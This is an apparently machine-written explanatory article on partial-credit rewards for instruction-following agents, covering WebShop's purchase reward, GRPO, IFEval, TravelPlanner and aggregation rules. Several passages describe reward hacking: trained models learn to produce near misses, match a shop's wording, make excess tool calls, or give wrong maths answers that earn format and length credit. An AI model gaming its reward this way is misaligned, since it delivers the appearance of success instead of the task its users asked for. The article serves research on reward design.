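# Partial-credit rewards for instruction-following agents, and how they can favour near misses

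## Rewards that count satisfied requirements

A partial-credit reward is a number that rises with the share of a request that a computer system has fulfilled. Researchers use such rewards to train and grade instruction-following agents, which are programs that do tasks such as buying a product on a website, writing a text to order or planning a trip. Most of these agents are now built on large language models. Most instructions ask for several things. Each thing that can be checked separately is a requirement, and the program or model that decides whether an outcome meets it is a checker. The main alternative to partial credit is a sparse success reward, also called a binary or all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 when the outcome meets every requirement and 0 otherwise.

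Suppose a shopper asks for a waterproof shoe with a soft sole, in size 9, for under 90 dollars. That makes four requirements. Here are the rewards for three possible purchases, with each requirement worth a quarter:

| Purchase | Requirements met | Partial-credit reward | Sparse success reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterproof, soft sole, size 9, 80 dollars | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Waterproof, soft sole, size 8, 80 dollars | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0 |
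| Canvas, stiff sole, size 9, 60 dollars | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both rewards are highest for the first shoe. The partial-credit reward is higher for the size 8 shoe than for the canvas one, while the sparse reward is 0 for both.

The size 8 shoe is a near miss, an outcome that meets most of the requirements but not all of them, and so fails the request as stated. How bad a near miss is depends on which requirement it breaks. A size 8 shoe is little use to someone who wears a size 9. A shoe in the right size at 92 dollars would also earn 0.75, but many shoppers would keep it. In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) use the term "reward ambiguity" for this problem, in which two outputs can have the same average while breaking different requirements.

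The request adapts an example from *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a simulated online shop built for training and testing shopping agents, with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written instructions. The original request specifies a colour instead of a size. WebShop's reward is also the share of requirements satisfied, but multiplied by a factor for the type of product.

### From a reward to a change in behaviour

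An agent is a system that takes a sequence of actions toward a goal. In WebShop, the agent reads a web page and either types a search query or clicks a button, such as a product title, a colour or the link back to the search page. An episode is one attempt at one instruction, and it ends when the agent clicks "Buy". The environment computes a reward only when the episode ends, so searching and comparing products affect the reward only if they improve the final choice. When a language model writes text to follow an instruction, the episode is usually a single response, and the model receives the reward after completing it.

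Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. It changes the agent's policy, the set of probabilities with which the agent picks its next action or output. Policy gradient methods, a large family within reinforcement learning, let the agent make some attempts, then raise the probability of outputs whose reward is above the current average and lower the probability of those below it. The difference from the average is the advantage, which *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) defines as an output's reward minus the expected reward under the current policy.

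Nobody can compute that expected reward exactly for a large model, so each method needs an estimate. GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses the group's own average. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company whose researchers introduced GRPO, gives the advantage of output *i* in a group of *G* outputs as

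$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where *r* is the reward and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. An output's advantage therefore depends entirely on its company. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason why GRPO users often sample far more outputs per prompt than users of other methods do.

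If the three shoes form one such group, the average reward under partial credit is 0.75, so the full match has an advantage of about 1.2, the near miss exactly 0 and the canvas shoe about −1.2. Under the sparse reward, the full match has an advantage of about 1.4 and the other two about −0.7 each.

Early in training, the full match will often be missing, leaving only the near miss and the canvas shoe. The sparse rewards are then both 0, so neither purchase is above the average and the agent learns nothing from the pair. Under partial credit, the near miss has an advantage of +1, and training makes purchases like it more likely. This helps if buying the size 8 shoe is a step towards buying the size 9, but it does harm if the agent simply gets used to ignoring sizes.

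### Score and success rate

Partial-credit and all-or-nothing rewards can each be averaged over many tasks, and Yao and colleagues report both averages for WebShop. The score is the average partial-credit reward times 100, and the success rate is the share of instructions on which the agent earned the full reward of 1.

The partial-credit score and the success rate can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose two agents each receive 100 requests with four requirements per request. The first agent meets three of the four every time, a near miss that gives it a score of 75 and a success rate of zero. The second meets all four on half the requests and only one on the rest, so its score is 62.5 and its success rate is 50%. The rankings differ because every additional requirement met raises the score, but the success rate rises only when an agent meets all four.

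A milder case occurred in WebShop itself, when Yao and colleagues took an agent trained on human demonstrations and trained it further by policy gradient. Its score rose from 59.9 to 62.4, while its success rate slipped from 29.1% to 28.7%. That drop is only about two purchases across 500 test instructions, too small to mean much, but the higher score did not come with more completed requests. Human experts in the same test also had a gap between the two measures, with a score of 82.1 and a success rate of 59.6%.

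Part of the gap between an agent's score and its success rate comes from multiplying probabilities. If an agent meets each requirement with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, its score averages 80 however long the request is. Its success rate is 0.8 raised to the power of the number of requirements, which is 41% for four requirements and 17% for eight. A competent agent can therefore have a very low success rate on long requests and still score well.

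### The same two measures under other names

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test of 541 prompts with requirements that a simple program can verify, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. It reports the same two measures as the shopping research, under different names. The first is the share of individual requirements that a model follows, and the second is the share of prompts in which it follows every requirement. GPT-4 scored 83.6% on the first and 76.9% on the second, while the smaller PaLM 2 S scored 55.8% and 43.1%. These gaps are modest because the prompts have few requirements, about one and a half each on average.

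Both counts are still in use, and one can still rise more than the other. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that a new training method raised the share of fully correct IFEval prompts by 2.22 percentage points over a comparison model, but the share of single requirements satisfied by only 0.96 points. That is 12 more fully correct prompts for a net gain of 8 requirements, which is possible only because the remaining failures were concentrated in fewer prompts.

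"Instruction-level accuracy" means different things in these papers. In IFEval, it counts single requirements. Zhang and colleagues use "instruction" for the whole request, so their instruction-level accuracy is 1 only if a response meets every requirement, and their constraint-level accuracy is the share of requirements it meets. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by using the names Constraint Satisfaction Rate and All-or-Nothing.

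*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent can write a multi-day itinerary that meets the traveller's stated needs, such as a budget or a room that allows pets, and follows eight common-sense rules, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice. The micro pass rate is the number of constraints met across all plans divided by the number that applied. The macro pass rate is the share of plans that meet every constraint in one category, either common sense or stated needs. Only the final pass rate, the share of plans that meet every constraint in both categories, measures success on the whole request. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) uses the same protocol.

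| Source | Share of requirements met | All requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Task score | Success rate |
| Zhou and colleagues | Instruction-level accuracy | Prompt-level accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues | Constraint-level accuracy | Instruction-level accuracy |
| *Rubrics to Tokens* | Constraint Satisfaction Rate | All-or-Nothing |
| Xie and colleagues | Micro pass rate | Macro pass rate (one category), final pass rate (whole plan) |

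The entries in the middle column are similar but not identical. A micro pass rate pools all requirements, so a request with ten requirements counts more than a request with two. A WebShop-style score computes a reward for each request and then averages them, so every request counts equally.

The gap between the share of constraints met and the share of plans that meet them all is much wider in the travel figures than in IFEval, because there are eight common-sense rules to satisfy. GPT-4-Turbo, given all the necessary travel information in advance, met 80.6% of the common-sense constraints, but only 15.2% of its plans met all that applied. If it had met each of the eight independently at the average rate, about 18% of its plans would have passed. That estimate is rough because success varied by constraint. The model never repeated an attraction, but it got the minimum hotel stay right only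 about a third of the time. Its final pass rate was 4.4%. A simple program that always looked for the cheapest choice met 72% of the common-sense constraints but produced no plan that met them all.

GPT-5, a newer model, had almost the same micro rate as GPT-4-Turbo but a clearly better macro rate. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, tested it on the harder version of the task, where the agent has to look up flights and hotels itself. GPT-5 met 81.0% of the common-sense constraints, and 23.4% of its plans met all of them. The two tests differ too much to compare the models fairly, but they do show that a micro rate near 80% is a poor guide to how many plans are usable.

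### Why designers give credit for parts

The sparse reward seems to match what the shopper wants if all four requirements matter, but an untrained agent may almost never earn it. Zhang and colleagues describe this problem for text. A weak initial model can fail to meet all the constraints at once even after many attempts, and a reward that is nearly always 0 carries hardly any information.

Zhu and colleagues tested two open models on the travel task before any training. Qwen3-32B produced a fully correct plan for 0.6% of the queries, and the smaller Qwen3-8B produced none. In training, they sampled attempts in groups of eight. At a success probability of 0.6% per attempt, about 95% of these groups contain no success, and more do if the rare successes cluster on a few easy queries. In those groups all eight sparse rewards are zero, so every advantage is also zero. But the 32B model already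 met 27.5% of the common-sense constraints, so its attempts did differ in quality, and a reward that counts constraints can reflect the difference.

The simplest remedy for sparse binary rewards is to average the rewards for individual constraints. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) computes a reward for each constraint in an instruction and gives GRPO the mean as the reward for the whole response. *ScopeIF* (2026) also addresses this sparsity, adding credit according to how narrowly a response misses a single constraint. According to Zhang and colleagues, averaging makes training more stable but could teach the model to neglect certain constraints, because a response with a high average may still break a constraint that a lower-ranked response meets.

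Any reward the designer picks is a proxy reward, the number that training raises rather than the outcome the designer wants. Shang and colleagues point out that this is true even when a program does the checking, since tests for a piece of code, for example, never cover everything the code should do. Partial credit adds another discrepancy. If a shopper has no use for a size 8 shoe, an agent that picks one should get a reward of 0, not 0.75. The sparse reward can be the worse proxy, though, when people would find a partly correct result useful. A week's itinerary that repeats one restaurant breaks a TravelPlanner rule, but most travellers would still prefer it to no itinerary.

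Partial credit can help an agent reach full success, but it can also lead the agent to partial success instead. Shang and colleagues find that the effect depends largely on where training starts. Partial credit can hold training back if the initial policy is noticeably more likely to produce partly correct outputs than fully correct ones. This is a problem because designers turn to partial credit for exactly this kind of agent, one that often gets part of a request right but seldom all of it.

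## How the WebShop purchase reward is built and checked

WebShop's reward is simple enough to calculate by hand, so a reader can trace exactly where the credit for a near miss comes from. The products in the simulated shop are real listings that Yao and colleagues copied from Amazon, in five categories: fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food. When the shopper, a person or a program, clicks "Buy", the environment compares the purchase with a stored list of the instruction's requirements and returns a number between 0 and 1.

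### Where the list of requirements comes from

Yao and colleagues built each stored list of requirements from a target product. They showed a paid worker the product, with its title, category, attributes and buying options. The worker wrote a request for it, as if speaking to a shopping assistant, and ticked the attributes and options that the request mentioned. The researchers added a price limit above the product's price. The ticked attributes and options and the price limit are the requirements. The target product meets all of them, so every request has at least one full match in the shop.

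The wording of the request doesn't affect the reward. If the worker ticked "waterproof" but wrote that the shoe should be good in the rain, the program checks for "waterproof", and the shopper has to work out the connection. The workers' guidelines encouraged this kind of paraphrase. A feature that a worker wrote down but forgot to tick has no effect on the reward, and a box that a worker ticked by accident counts against a shopper who follows the request faithfully.

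An attribute is a short phrase describing a fixed property of the product, such as "soft sole". To build the set of attributes, the researchers collected two-word phrases from titles and descriptions and ranked them by TF-IDF, a standard score that is high for phrases common in one text but rare in most others. They read the top 200 phrases in each category and removed those that made no sense on their own ("oz ml") or were not specific enough ("hair color"). This left 670 attributes, and the average product has about three.

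An option is a setting on the product page, such as a size or a colour, and the shop has more than 840,000 different ones. If a shoe lacks a soft sole, the shopper has to find another shoe, but correcting a wrong size may take only one click. The guidelines require human shoppers to select the requested options even if the product's title already mentions them.

An agent can read a product's title and description, the source of the attributes, but it cannot see which phrases were chosen as attributes. If the page listed them, an agent could do well by comparing a few tags with the request, without reading the description. Photos do not count towards a match. For example, the guidelines tell shoppers not to treat a pair of socks as a match if they look blue in the picture but their text never mentions blue.

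### The formula, worked through

In shorter notation than Yao and colleagues use, the reward for a purchase is

$$r = t \cdot \frac{a + o + p}{A + O + 1}$$

*A* is the number of attributes the user requested, and *a* is how many of those the purchased product has. *O* is the number of options the user requested, and *o* is how many of those the shopper selected. The term *p* is 1 if the product's price is within the limit and 0 if it is not.

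The denominator is the number of requested attributes plus the number of requested options, plus 1 for the price, so the fraction is the share of requirements met. It is multiplied by a type factor, *t*, which is between 0 and 1 and depends on whether the purchase is the right kind of product.

The request for a waterproof shoe with a soft sole, in size 9, for under 90 dollars has two attributes, one option and a price limit, so the bottom of the fraction is 4. Here are four possible purchases:

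| Purchase | Attributes met | Options met | Price met | Share | Type factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterproof shoe, soft sole, size 9, 80 dollars | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | Yes | 4/4 | 1 | 1 |
| The same shoe in size 8, 80 dollars | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | Yes | 3/4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| A similar shoe in size 9, 92 dollars | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | No | 3/4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Waterproof covers to wear over shoes, soft sole, size 9, 20 dollars | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | Yes | 4/4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

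The shoe covers meet every requirement on the list, so they would earn the full reward without the type factor. Their factor of 0.1 in the table is based on the assumption that their title has little in common with the target shoe's.

Each check in the sum either passes or fails, although the total can give partial credit. A shoe at 92 dollars loses a quarter of the total, the same as a shoe at 900 dollars, and size 8.5 loses as much as size 4. All the requirements count equally, though Yao and colleagues note that a designer could give more weight to attributes, options or price.

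The price limit is the easiest requirement to meet, because it is always above the price of a product that fits. In samples of human purchases, 95% of those by average workers and all of those by experts were within the limit. A shopper who gets nothing else right can usually still earn this part of the reward, which is large when the request is short. With one attribute and one option, it is a third of the total. This is one reason a crude rule still scored 45.6 by pasting the instruction into the search box and buying the first result without selecting any options.

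A purchase other than the target product can earn a reward of 1. For example, many different red shirts meet a request for a red shirt. The fraction compares the purchase only with the ticked requirements, while the type factor compares it with the target product itself.

### The type factor

Two products can share all the requested attributes and options and still be very different. Yao and colleagues give the example of butter and plant-based meat, which may both be cruelty-free, free of genetically modified ingredients and sold in packs of two. If the reward depended only on matching attributes and options, an agent asked for plant-based meat could buy butter and earn the full reward.

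The type factor guards against this by comparing the target's title with the purchase's. A language-processing program picks out the nouns in both titles, and the title match is the share of the target's nouns that also occur in the purchase's title. The factor also uses product categories, such as the chain of headings that Amazon lists above a product (an eye mask might be under beauty, then skin care, then eyes). The factor can be 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1.

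The paper's appendix seems to misstate the rule for 0.5. As printed, the factor is 0.5 when the title match is above 0.2 and the categories also match, though together these are the best evidence that the purchase is the right kind of product. A shopper who bought the target itself would have a title match of 1 and matching categories, so the reward could never exceed 0.5. The researchers cannot have used this rule, because human experts earned the full reward on more than half of the test instructions.

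The released code works the other way round. It checks for three signs that the purchase is the right kind of product: a title match above 0.2, at least two shared category headings, or the same sub-category name, which is the search term the researchers used to collect the product from Amazon. It lowers the factor from 1 to 0.5 only if all three are missing. It then applies the two stricter levels, whatever the categories are.

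| Title match with the target | Category or sub-category matches | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0 but below 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

Categories therefore affect the reward only when the title match is between 0.1 and 0.2. In one purchase scored by this code, a shopper wanted a set of eyeshadow brushes but bought eyeshadow powder. The listing met every requirement, including an option called "d", but the title match was 0.15 and neither category test passed, so the reward was 0.5.

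Counting shared nouns is a rough way to judge what a product is. Amazon titles are often long strings of selling points, so two listings for the same sort of thing may have few nouns in common. One shopper who wanted fluoride-free toothpaste bought a fluoride-free toothpaste, but its title contained only about 6% of the target's nouns, so the factor fell to 0.1 and the reward was 0.07 instead of 0.67. In a similar case from the WebShop paper, a worker asked to buy a birthday cake jar candle bought a birthday candle in a tin and earned 0.03. That reward is so low that the factor must have been 0.1, even though the product was a candle. Yao and colleagues use this purchase to illustrate impatience, since the worker bought the first product they clicked on.

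The factor can also be too high. In another scored purchase, the shopper was asked for a lightweight Windows desktop computer and bought a portable hard drive. The factor stayed at 1 because the drive's title listed desktops among the compatible machines and the drive was in a matching category. The purchase scored 0.5 because it was within the price limit, even though a hard drive can't do the job of a computer.

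The type factor is a gate, which is a factor or condition that reduces or removes all other credit when one requirement fails. WebShop has a gate only for the kind of product. A request for size 9 is one requirement among several, so a shoe in the wrong size keeps the rest of its credit.

### How the researchers checked the reward

Everything in the formula depends on the checkers, which can make mistakes. A checker can mark a requirement as failed when the purchase meets it (a false negative), which makes a full match look like a near miss. It can also mark a requirement as met when the purchase breaks it (a false positive), which makes a near miss look like a full match.

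Yao and colleagues checked their automatic scores against human judgement. They randomly sampled 100 shopping episodes by average workers and 100 by experts, and rescored each purchase by hand. They used the same formula but gave credit for synonyms, so a listing with "easy carry" met a request for "lightweight". Clear mistakes still counted as misses. For example, a shopper who chose blue when the page also offered the requested cyan received no credit for the colour. To avoid bias, they compared the new scores with the automatic ones only after they had finished scoring.

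| Part of the reward | Average workers, automatic | Average workers, by hand | Experts, automatic | Experts, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 95.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Type | 92.9 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Attributes | 71.7 | 75.3 | 78.1 | 88.2 |
| Options | 50.5 | 57.0 | 56.1 | 66.8 |
| Overall | 74.9 | 76.3 | 81.5 | 89.9 |

(The paper labels the options row "Result", but options are the only part of the formula it can refer to.)

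For average workers, the automatic and manual scores were close overall, at 74.9 and 76.3, and 87% of the automatic scores were within 10% of the manual ones. Their correlation was 0.856, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. For experts, the automatic score was 81.5 and the manual score 89.9, with a correlation of 0.773. Synonyms and similar wording were the main source of error.

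The automatic scoring was less accurate for the better shoppers. Experts fell 18.5 points short of a perfect score on the automatic measure, and human scoring reduced that gap by 8.4 points, nearly half. This is probably because experts more often found a suitable product whose listing used different words from the instruction, while average workers more often bought something that was clearly wrong. If so, the automatic score will understate an expert-level agent's ability by more than a weak agent's.

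In every category, the manual score was at least as high as the automatic one, and Yao and colleagues conclude that the automatic reward is a reasonably close lower bound on true performance. That is probably right for missed synonyms, but the test was not designed to find false positives. The procedure had a rule for adding credit when the words differed but none for removing it when the words agreed and the product was wrong. The purchases also came from people, who have far less opportunity to find cases where the checker is too generous than a program that learns from the reward over many thousands of purchases.

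### What strict matching does to training

Matching in the released code is a little more lenient than the formula suggests. The code accepts two phrases as a match if their string similarity score is above 85 out of 100. It also accepts an attribute if the exact phrase appears anywhere in the product's title, feature list or description. These rules handle differences in word order and some differences in spelling, but not synonyms.

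Some purchases lost credit even though the shopper's choices matched the request. One shopper wanted a shirt in size 2x and clicked the button for "xx-large", which is the same size, but received no credit for the option. Another wanted a refurbished computer with an i5 processor and 8 gigabytes of memory for under 730 dollars, and bought a renewed one with the same processor and memory for 300 dollars. Only the price earned credit, so the reward was a third.

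Errors like these reduce the success rate more than the score. Suppose a checker misses a true match 10% of the time for each of the two attributes and the option in the shoe request, and always gets the price right. A shopper who always buys a perfect shoe will score 92.5 on average, because the three fallible checks make up three quarters of the reward and a tenth of that is lost. The success rate will be only about 73%, because all three of those checks have to be right (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). An all-or-nothing reward built on the same checkers would give that shopper 0 for more than a quarter of the perfect purchases. Partial credit reduces the effect of checker errors on the reward, an advantage that doesn't depend on how hard the task is.

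But partial credit can also give a full match and a near miss the same reward. Suppose an agent attempts the same request twice and buys a different shoe each time. The first shoe has "soft sole" in its listing but is a size 8. The second is a size 9, and its listing mentions a cushioned sole. A shopper would keep the size 9 and return the size 8, but both earn 0.75, so training raises or lowers the probability of both purchases by the same amount. If the agent finds a third shoe in size 9 with the exact phrase "soft sole", that shoe earns 1 and training will favour it. Over many requests, the agent learns to look for the shop's wording as well as the properties it describes.

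Yao and colleagues propose a more faithful reward as future work. It would recognise synonyms in the context of the particular product and request, and determine whether they earn extra points. For example, blue could be a fair substitute for cyan if the page has no cyan, but it is a mistake if cyan is one of the choices. A plain list of synonyms would treat both cases alike. To tell them apart, a checker must consider the other options the shopper could have selected, which the current formula does not include.

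### Attributes that almost any product has

Some attributes are too general to narrow down the choice much. Yao and colleagues list this among the limitations of the task and give "easy to use" as an example. A request for an easy-to-use body scrubber in a certain colour, with a price limit, has three requirements. Most scrubbers in the shop are within the price limit, and sellers describe a great many of them as easy to use, so a shopper can ignore the colour and still expect a reward of about 0.67. Even if the check for "easy to use" is accurate, passing it is weak evidence that the shopper chose well.

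Generic attributes raise the score, but GRPO limits the harm they do in training because it subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that every purchase in a group is the right kind of product, and that each meets some number *k* of the request's *n* requirements, where *k* can differ between purchases. If the request also included "easy to use", and every purchase met it, each reward would change from *k*/*n* to (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1). Rewards below 1 would rise, and the differences between rewards would all shrink by the same factor. The standard deviation would shrink by that factor too, so every advantage would stay the same.

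The same applies to a checker error that affects every attempt. If no listing in the shop can match a certain option because of how a worker recorded it, all purchases lose the same credit and none gains an advantage. Only errors that affect some purchases and not others, such as a missed synonym, change an agent's behaviour. A score is more easily distorted, because it is not compared with a group and includes all the easy credit.

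Options can have the opposite fault and be too specific, such as "d17(dedicated right, back)" in WebShop. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent might use such an option as a clue to find the product while ignoring the rest of the instruction. An agent that searches for a string that occurs in only one listing may find the target immediately. The target has all the requested attributes, so every check is correct and the agent earns the full reward. But the agent has learned to search for unusual strings, which will not help with a request for an ordinary waterproof shoe.

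The reward also produces real false positives. A shopper who asked for a medium t-shirt with long sleeves bought a medium shirt with "Short Sleeve" in its title and received the maximum reward of 1. Sleeve length was the only attribute requested apart from size and price, so the purchase was clearly a near miss. The formula can't correct this error because no purchase can earn more than 1.

### A looser check, for tool calls

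Matching names without comparing contents produces many more errors of this kind. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) use such a check in a reward for tool use, along with other checks that partly make up for it. They trained language models to complete tasks by calling tools, which are functions that do things like transfer money or add an event to a calendar. Their training environment has 343 tools on 20 simulated services, including a bank, an email account and a travel booking site. The tools really run, so a transfer changes an account's balance.

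One part of their reward, called coverage, has much the same structure as the fraction in WebShop:

$$R_{\text{coverage}} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} m(g) \cdot o(g)$$

*G* is the set of steps in a reference solution, and |*G*| is the number of steps. For each step *g*, *m*(*g*) is 1 if the model made a matching call and 0 otherwise. *o*(*g*) is 1 if the model had already made the calls that *g* depends on. Coverage is therefore the share of required steps that the model completed in a valid order.

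The definition of a match is loose. A tool call has arguments, each with a name and a value. A bank transfer, for example, might have a recipient, "Anna", and an amount, 50. A call counts as a match if it includes all the argument names in the reference step, even if the values differ. Abdelaziz and colleagues explain that requiring the names prevents superficial matches, where a model calls the right function with entirely wrong parameters. This requirement does rule out a call that omits the recipient. But if the user asks to send 50 dollars to Anna and the model sends 500 dollars to Ben, the step still counts as covered because all the argument names are present.

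Most of the other parts of the reward would not catch this error either. A part called validity gives equal credit for three things: the function exists, the required arguments are present with the right types, and the call runs without an error. If Ben has an account and the user has 500 dollars, the transfer passes all three. Another part rewards calls to tools that appear in the reference solution, and the transfer tool does. Only a separate term for argument values distinguishes Anna from Ben. Abdelaziz and colleagues describe this term as a signal with a smaller weight and report that it is especially useful in multi-turn conversations. The correct transfer earns a higher total reward, but a transfer of the wrong sum to the wrong person still earns most of the credit.

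Coverage has another weakness, which WebShop avoids by letting the shopper buy only once. Each extra call gives a model another chance to match a step in the reference solution. A WebShop agent would have a similar incentive if it could buy ten pairs of shoes and keep the credit for the best one. Abdelaziz and colleagues found that rewards of this type encourage models to make too many calls, so they subtract a penalty when the number of calls exceeds a budget, set at the number in the reference solution plus some slack. With 50% slack, a task that needs four calls has a budget of six, and the penalty grows with the excess. The penalty limits how many guesses a model can make, but it does not make the matching stricter.

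Comparing values exactly would bring back the problem of synonyms. A date can be "7 October" or "2026-10-07", and a user may write "Anna" when the bank needs an account number. Designers can reduce false negatives by accepting more variation, but this usually increases false positives. The right balance depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A missed synonym in a shopping request makes training less efficient, whereas an agent that has learned to treat the recipient of a payment as a minor detail could do real damage.

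### The same construction for written text

Rewards for written text have the same parts: a list of requirements, a check for each and a sum. Suppose a user asks for a product review of fewer than 100 words, with no commas, that mentions the battery and has a friendly tone. A program can count the words and look for commas. Researchers call these hard constraints, because a fixed rule can check them. The friendly tone is a soft constraint, which no simple rule can recognise, so the designer has to use a model to judge it. *Instructions are all you need* uses rules for the hard constraints and a trained model for the soft ones.

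The mention of the battery falls in between. A program can search for the word "battery", but it would fail a review that praises a phone for running two days on a single charge. This is the same problem as with "lightweight" and "easy carry". The search could also pass a review that mentions the battery only to complain that the box did not contain one. A model would probably handle both cases better, but its mistakes would be harder to predict.

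Rules can be too strict even for hard constraints. For example, a program that checks whether a response is valid structured data will fail a correct answer if the model puts a polite sentence in front of it. Zhou and colleagues therefore reported a second, looser set of results in IFEval. The loose check runs each rule on several versions of the response, such as one without its first line, one without its last line and one without the asterisks that mark bold text. The requirement counts as met if any version passes. GPT-4 followed every requirement in 79.3% of the prompts on the loose check, compared with 76.9% on the strict one.

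The looser check may pass a response that deserves to fail, because an edited version can meet a requirement that the original does not. For example, if a user sets a limit of 100 words and the response has 105, removing a six-word closing line brings it under the limit. The requirement then counts as met, even though the user still receives all 105 words.

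## Combining the requirements into one number

After the checkers have passed or failed each requirement, the designer needs a rule for combining the results into one reward, a step researchers call aggregation. The simplest rule is the average, which is also the core of WebShop's formula. Averaging assumes that the user would trade any requirement for any other at the same rate, so it isn't a neutral choice.

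If the reward is an average over *n* requirements, breaking one of them lowers it by 1/*n*. A near miss that breaks one requirement therefore earns 0.75 when there are four requirements, 0.9 when there are ten and 0.95 when there are twenty. People usually add details to a request because they want something specific, but with averaging, each added detail reduces the penalty for ignoring any of the others.

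### A higher average with fewer completed requests

Score and success rate can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose agent X always meets three requirements out of four, as in the earlier example. Its score is 75 and its success rate is 0%. Agent Y meets all four 60% of the time and only one the rest of the time, so its success rate is 60% but its score is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 25 = 70. X has the higher average reward, although it never completes a request.

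Y would have to succeed on more than two thirds of the requests to overtake X. This threshold rises with the number of requirements in a request. If X always meets nine requirements out of ten, and Y meets either all ten or just one, Y has to meet all ten more than 89% of the time.

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They trained language models on maths problems with three equally weighted rewards, for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while the share of correct answers fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. A wrong answer with the right format and length earned 2 out of 3, and such answers soon dominated.

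The two rankings also diverge in Yuan and colleagues' final test results. After training with fixed equal weights, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved an average of 37.5% of the problems across three maths benchmarks, down from 55.9% before training. Its format and length scores were both about 94, so the average of the three measures was 75.4. They also trained a copy with weights that shift during training towards rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving. That copy solved 60.7% of the problems, but its average across the three measures was only 66.8. With fixed weights, though, a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, improved from 8.5% to 15.9% correct.

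When GRPO adds up raw rewards, the ones that vary most have the most influence, so the reward for a text's length can outweigh a pass-or-fail check on its format. A variant called GDPO corrects for this by normalising each reward separately before combining them. *RVPO* (2026) points out that a high score for length can still offset a failed format check, and calls this "constraint neglect".

### Six rules on the same purchases

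The table below applies six aggregation rules to the request for a waterproof shoe with a soft sole, in size 9, for under 90 dollars. The weighted sum gives size a weight of 0.4 and each of the other requirements 0.2. The gate is an equally weighted sum that drops to 0 if the size is wrong. The last column gives half the reward in proportion to the share of requirements met, and the other half only if all of them are met.

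| Purchase | Met | Equal sum | Weighted sum | Product | Minimum | Gate on size | Sum with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full match | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right except for size 8 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Right except for a price of 92 dollars | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Canvas, stiff sole, size 9, 60 dollars | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
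| Canvas, stiff sole, size 8, 60 dollars | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

The equal sum gives near misses the most reward overall. It also helps a learner that is far from success the most, because each additional requirement met raises the reward. The weighted sum distinguishes between the two near misses, as most shoppers would. But it gives the size 8 shoe the same reward as a canvas shoe with a stiff sole in size 9, so changing the weights has only changed which requirements can be traded off against each other.

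With pass-or-fail checks, the product and the minimum both equal the sparse success reward, so a purchase that meets three requirements but fails another earns no more than one that meets none.

A gate is a compromise that removes all credit for the wrong size but still gives 0.75 for the shoe that is two dollars over the limit. An agent that never selects the right size learns nothing from this reward, but it only has to meet that one requirement before the others begin to count.

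The bonus halves the reward for every incomplete purchase. Under GRPO, this makes no difference when no attempt in the group succeeds, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the halving. When the group includes a full match, the bonus lowers the near miss's advantage. In a group with the full match, the size 8 shoe and the canvas shoe in size 9, the near miss's advantage drops from 0 under the equal sum to about −0.5 with the bonus.

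The bonus also reverses the ranking of X and Y, with average rewards of 0.375 for X and 0.65 for Y. A much smaller bonus would be enough here, since Y overtakes X once the bonus is about 8% of the total. With ten requirements and the same 60% success rate for Y, it would have to be about 30%. (The comparison with sparse rewards later on includes a trial of such a hybrid on AdvancedIF, an instruction-following benchmark.)

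### Graded checks

The product and the minimum become more informative when a checker gives marks between 0 and 1. Suppose one text gets 0.7 on each of the four requirements, and another gets 0.9 on three of them and 0.1 on the fourth.

| Marks | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

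The average is the same for both texts, while the other three rules all favour the even one. The minimum favours it most, but it rises only when the worst mark improves. The product falls as requirements are added, even if the marks stay the same. The geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product, corrects for this. *C-MORAL* (2026) uses it to train a model that modifies molecules to improve several properties at once, and describes it as a continuous approximation of a minimum. The approximation is loose in this example, because the uneven text's geometric mean of 0.52 is much closer to its average than to its minimum.

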